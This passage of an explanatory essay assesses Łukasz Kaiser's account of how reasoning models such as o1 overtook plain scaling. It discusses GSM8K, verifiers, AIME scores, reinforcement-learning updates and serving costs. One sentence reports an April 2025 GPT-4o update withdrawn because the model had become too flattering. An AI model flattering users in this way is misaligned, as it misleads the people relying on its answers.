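where N is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 9.5 percentage points. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters the line gives about 35%, exactly the figure Kaiser remembered. It reaches 60% at around 80 trillion parameters, somewhat fewer than his "hundreds of trillions". But the line rises so slowly that 300 trillion would correspond to only about 65%, so his recollection is close.

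The line is for a fixed number of training problems. Cobbe and colleagues thought the 175-billion-parameter model might also reach 80% with at least 100 times as many problems, or about 750,000. Writing them would be a lot of work for contractors, but much more realistic than training a model thousands of times the size of GPT-3.

### What the 2021 models could already do

In the talk, Kaiser presented reasoning models as the alternative to adding more layers. They are usually still transformers, but they write a chain of thought before they answer. He used a GSM8K-style problem to show how this helps, with the model working through the arithmetic before giving the number.

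But the GPT-3 models in the 2021 paper already wrote out their steps. When Cobbe and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The 35% that Kaiser cited as the limit of scaling therefore came from models that showed their work. They also had a calculator, a program that worked out any calculation written in a special format and inserted the answer into the text.

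What these models lacked was training on their own attempts. They had learned to imitate solutions written by people, and a single mistake could ruin the rest of an answer. Cobbe and colleagues tried to fix this with a second model, called a verifier, in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a "generator" on the training solutions, but went through them only twice, because longer training made its attempts too similar.
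2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labeled each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. They trained the verifier to predict these labels.
4. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 new solutions, and the system returned the one that the verifier scored highest.

With 6 billion parameters, this system did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, so the verifier helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in size. But writing and checking 100 solutions with the small model takes about seven times as much computation as one attempt by the large one, if the solutions are equally long. Reasoning models similarly use more computation for each answer instead of being made much bigger.

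In its announcement, OpenAI reported that its system had scored 55% on a sample of the problems. A small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the same ones. According to the straight line above, a model without a verifier would have needed about 25 trillion parameters to score 55%. OpenAI had come close to Kaiser's 60% mark in the same month it published the discouraging forecast.

The verifier's training labels depended only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct. This weakness matters for later reasoning models. The small system's accuracy also started to fall when it chose from more than 400 solutions. Cobbe and colleagues thought a larger selection was more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly.

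### GPT-4 passed 90% anyway

Kaiser said it would have been "very hard and extremely expensive" to reach 90% on GSM8K by scaling. GPT-4 scored 92.0% in March 2023, up from 57.1% for GPT-3.5. Achiam and colleagues measured GPT-4's score on the pretrained model, before RLHF.

To get this score, GPT-4 was shown five worked examples and wrote a chain of thought before each answer. OpenAI had also mixed part of the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems, into the pretraining data. These were a tiny share of the total, and OpenAI checked that GSM8K's test problems weren't included. But Achiam and colleagues advise readers to treat the score as falling between what a model would get on an unfamiliar task and what it would get after training specifically for that task.

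The caveats matter most when comparing GPT-4 with models that had never seen GSM8K. They don't explain why GPT-4 did so much better than the 2021 models, which also wrote out their steps and went through the GSM8K training problems 20 times. Most of the difference must have come from better pretraining. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, but it is very unlikely to have had hundreds of trillions of parameters, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-3.

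The straight line was a reasonable description of GPT-3 models that differed only in size, but it turned out to be a poor forecast because OpenAI could also change the data and training method. Kaiser is right that adding layers alone was a slow way to improve, but GSM8K is not a good example of a problem that pretraining couldn't solve.

Another part of the GPT-4 report supports his view better. It lists a score of 87.3% for a system built on Chinchilla, which has only 70 billion parameters. The system's developers had fine-tuned it on the task, added reinforcement learning and used a second model to choose among its answers. By early 2023, then, both approaches could solve most grade-school maths problems, so comparing them required harder ones.

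### Pretrained models as a starting point

Kaiser's second lesson is that reasoning models can't learn from scratch. In the talk, he said their training has to start from a model that was trained on a lot of text and "has already some idea how to reason". He gave GPT-4 as an example of the models OpenAI started from, but did not say that o1 itself started from GPT-4.

Pretraining can adjust a model directly because the correct next token is known. A chain of thought has no single correct version, and the model chooses its tokens one at a time, which interrupts the sequence of calculations that ordinary training relies on. OpenAI therefore used reinforcement learning. The model works through a problem and gives an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the chains of thought that led to correct answers more likely.

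OpenAI hasn't published o1's exact algorithm. In the simplest textbook version, the change to the parameters is proportional to

(r − b) × ∇ log p

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the average result over several attempts, and p is the probability the model assigned to the chain it wrote. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of parameter change that raises log p fastest. If one of four attempts succeeds, b is 0.25. The correct chain gets a weight of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.25 and becomes less likely.

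If every attempt fails, r and b are both zero and the model learns nothing. A model with random parameters would almost never produce a correct solution. A pretrained model that solves a problem 5% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, which is enough for training to begin.

Reasoning models can also use tools during a chain of thought. Kaiser's example was a question about when the San Francisco zoo opens. An ordinary language model has to answer from its pretraining, and the hours may have changed since. A reasoning model can search the web and read the zoo's site. It learns one method from a few examples and can then use that method for any zoo, which is what Kaiser means by learning from less data.

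### The AIME scores

Kaiser's main evidence is the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it is easy to check and hard to guess. He said GPT-4o scored about 13% and GPT-4's score was very similar. The preview version of o1 scored 56% and o1 scored 83%. By October 2025, the best models scored above 90%. He recalled that even 80% had once seemed very far away.

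OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 gives these figures for a majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem. With one attempt, the three models scored about 9%, 45% and 74%. The improvement is just as striking, but 74% better reflects what a user would have got from a single answer.

RLHF also uses reinforcement learning, but it barely changed GPT-4's exam results and had not produced anything like this. o1's training rewarded correct answers instead of answers people preferred, and it let the model work through a problem before answering.

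Kaiser argued that o1 had learned this from very little data. Pretraining on much of the internet got a model to 13%, and training on a much smaller set of maths and coding problems took it past 80%. The second stage did use very little data, but it only worked because of the pretraining. His argument also counts only the problems that people supplied, not the text the model generated while training on them. Reinforcement learning saves data partly by using more computation on each problem.

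The method also needs answers that a program can check. Kaiser contrasted maths and code with telling a joke in a bar, where success depends on the audience and there is no answer key. He called training on "arbitrary data" the main remaining obstacle. He thought that if researchers overcame it, they could shift some of the training from pretraining to reinforcement learning and start from weaker pretrained models. He therefore sees heavy pretraining as necessary in practice today, but thinks this may change.

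### The S-curve and the cost of serving users

In November 2025, Kaiser said on investor Matt Turck's MAD Podcast that pretraining still worked but was high on its S-curve. Technologies often follow this curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

This doesn't contradict the scaling laws. Each further reduction in loss takes far more compute than the one before, so pretraining can follow its scaling law and still improve a model less than a newer method would with the same compute.

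Kaiser also pointed out that OpenAI's chips now have to serve ChatGPT's users as well as train new models. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as answering questions. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, and 100 million people then use it for 3,000 tokens a day each. After 100 days, serving them will have taken as much computation as training the model did. Serving a model half the size would take half as much computation each day.

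This favors distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The large model can supply a probability for every possible next token, which is more informative than the single token that came next in a text. Distillation makes the large model less useful as a product, but large-scale pretraining is still needed to produce a model for the small one to learn from. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's big pretraining project of early 2025, fits Kaiser's account. When OpenAI launched it, the company warned that the model was expensive to run and wasn't a replacement for GPT-4o.

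Kaiser added that too much RLHF makes models overly eager to please. OpenAI had run into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

### Sutskever's view and the models of 2026

Ilya Sutskever, Kaiser's former manager, went further that same month. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research from 2026. He predicted that another 100-fold increase in scale would help but would not transform what models could do.

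Kaiser and Sutskever agree that repeating the GPT-3 and GPT-4 approach at a larger scale won't be enough. Kaiser sounds less willing to say an era has ended, since he thinks pretraining still improves models and reasoning is at an early stage. Both have a stake in the question. Kaiser helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, and Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion and would benefit if new ideas mattered more than the largest computing budget. Better models in 2026 don't settle the question by themselves, because a developer can improve pretraining and reinforcement learning at the same time.

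Kaiser's expectation that reasoning models would become useful well beyond competitions has held up. Yann Dubois, who co-leads an OpenAI team that works on training after pretraining, describes the change in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an edited transcript of a 2026 MAD Podcast episode. He says that since around December 2025, OpenAI staff have been able to trust the models with a significant part of their work, and his team has moved its focus from competitions to usefulness.

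Kaiser has seen the same change in his own work. In his later interview with Unsupervised Learning, after he had left OpenAI, he said AI agents had made him ten times as productive in his research. He uses Codex every day, meaning OpenAI's coding agent rather than the 2021 model of the same name. But much of this work is programming, which a computer can check by running the code, so it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning works without checkable answers. The interview still describes that as an open problem, and Kaiser remained unsure whether transformers could ever generalize as people do.
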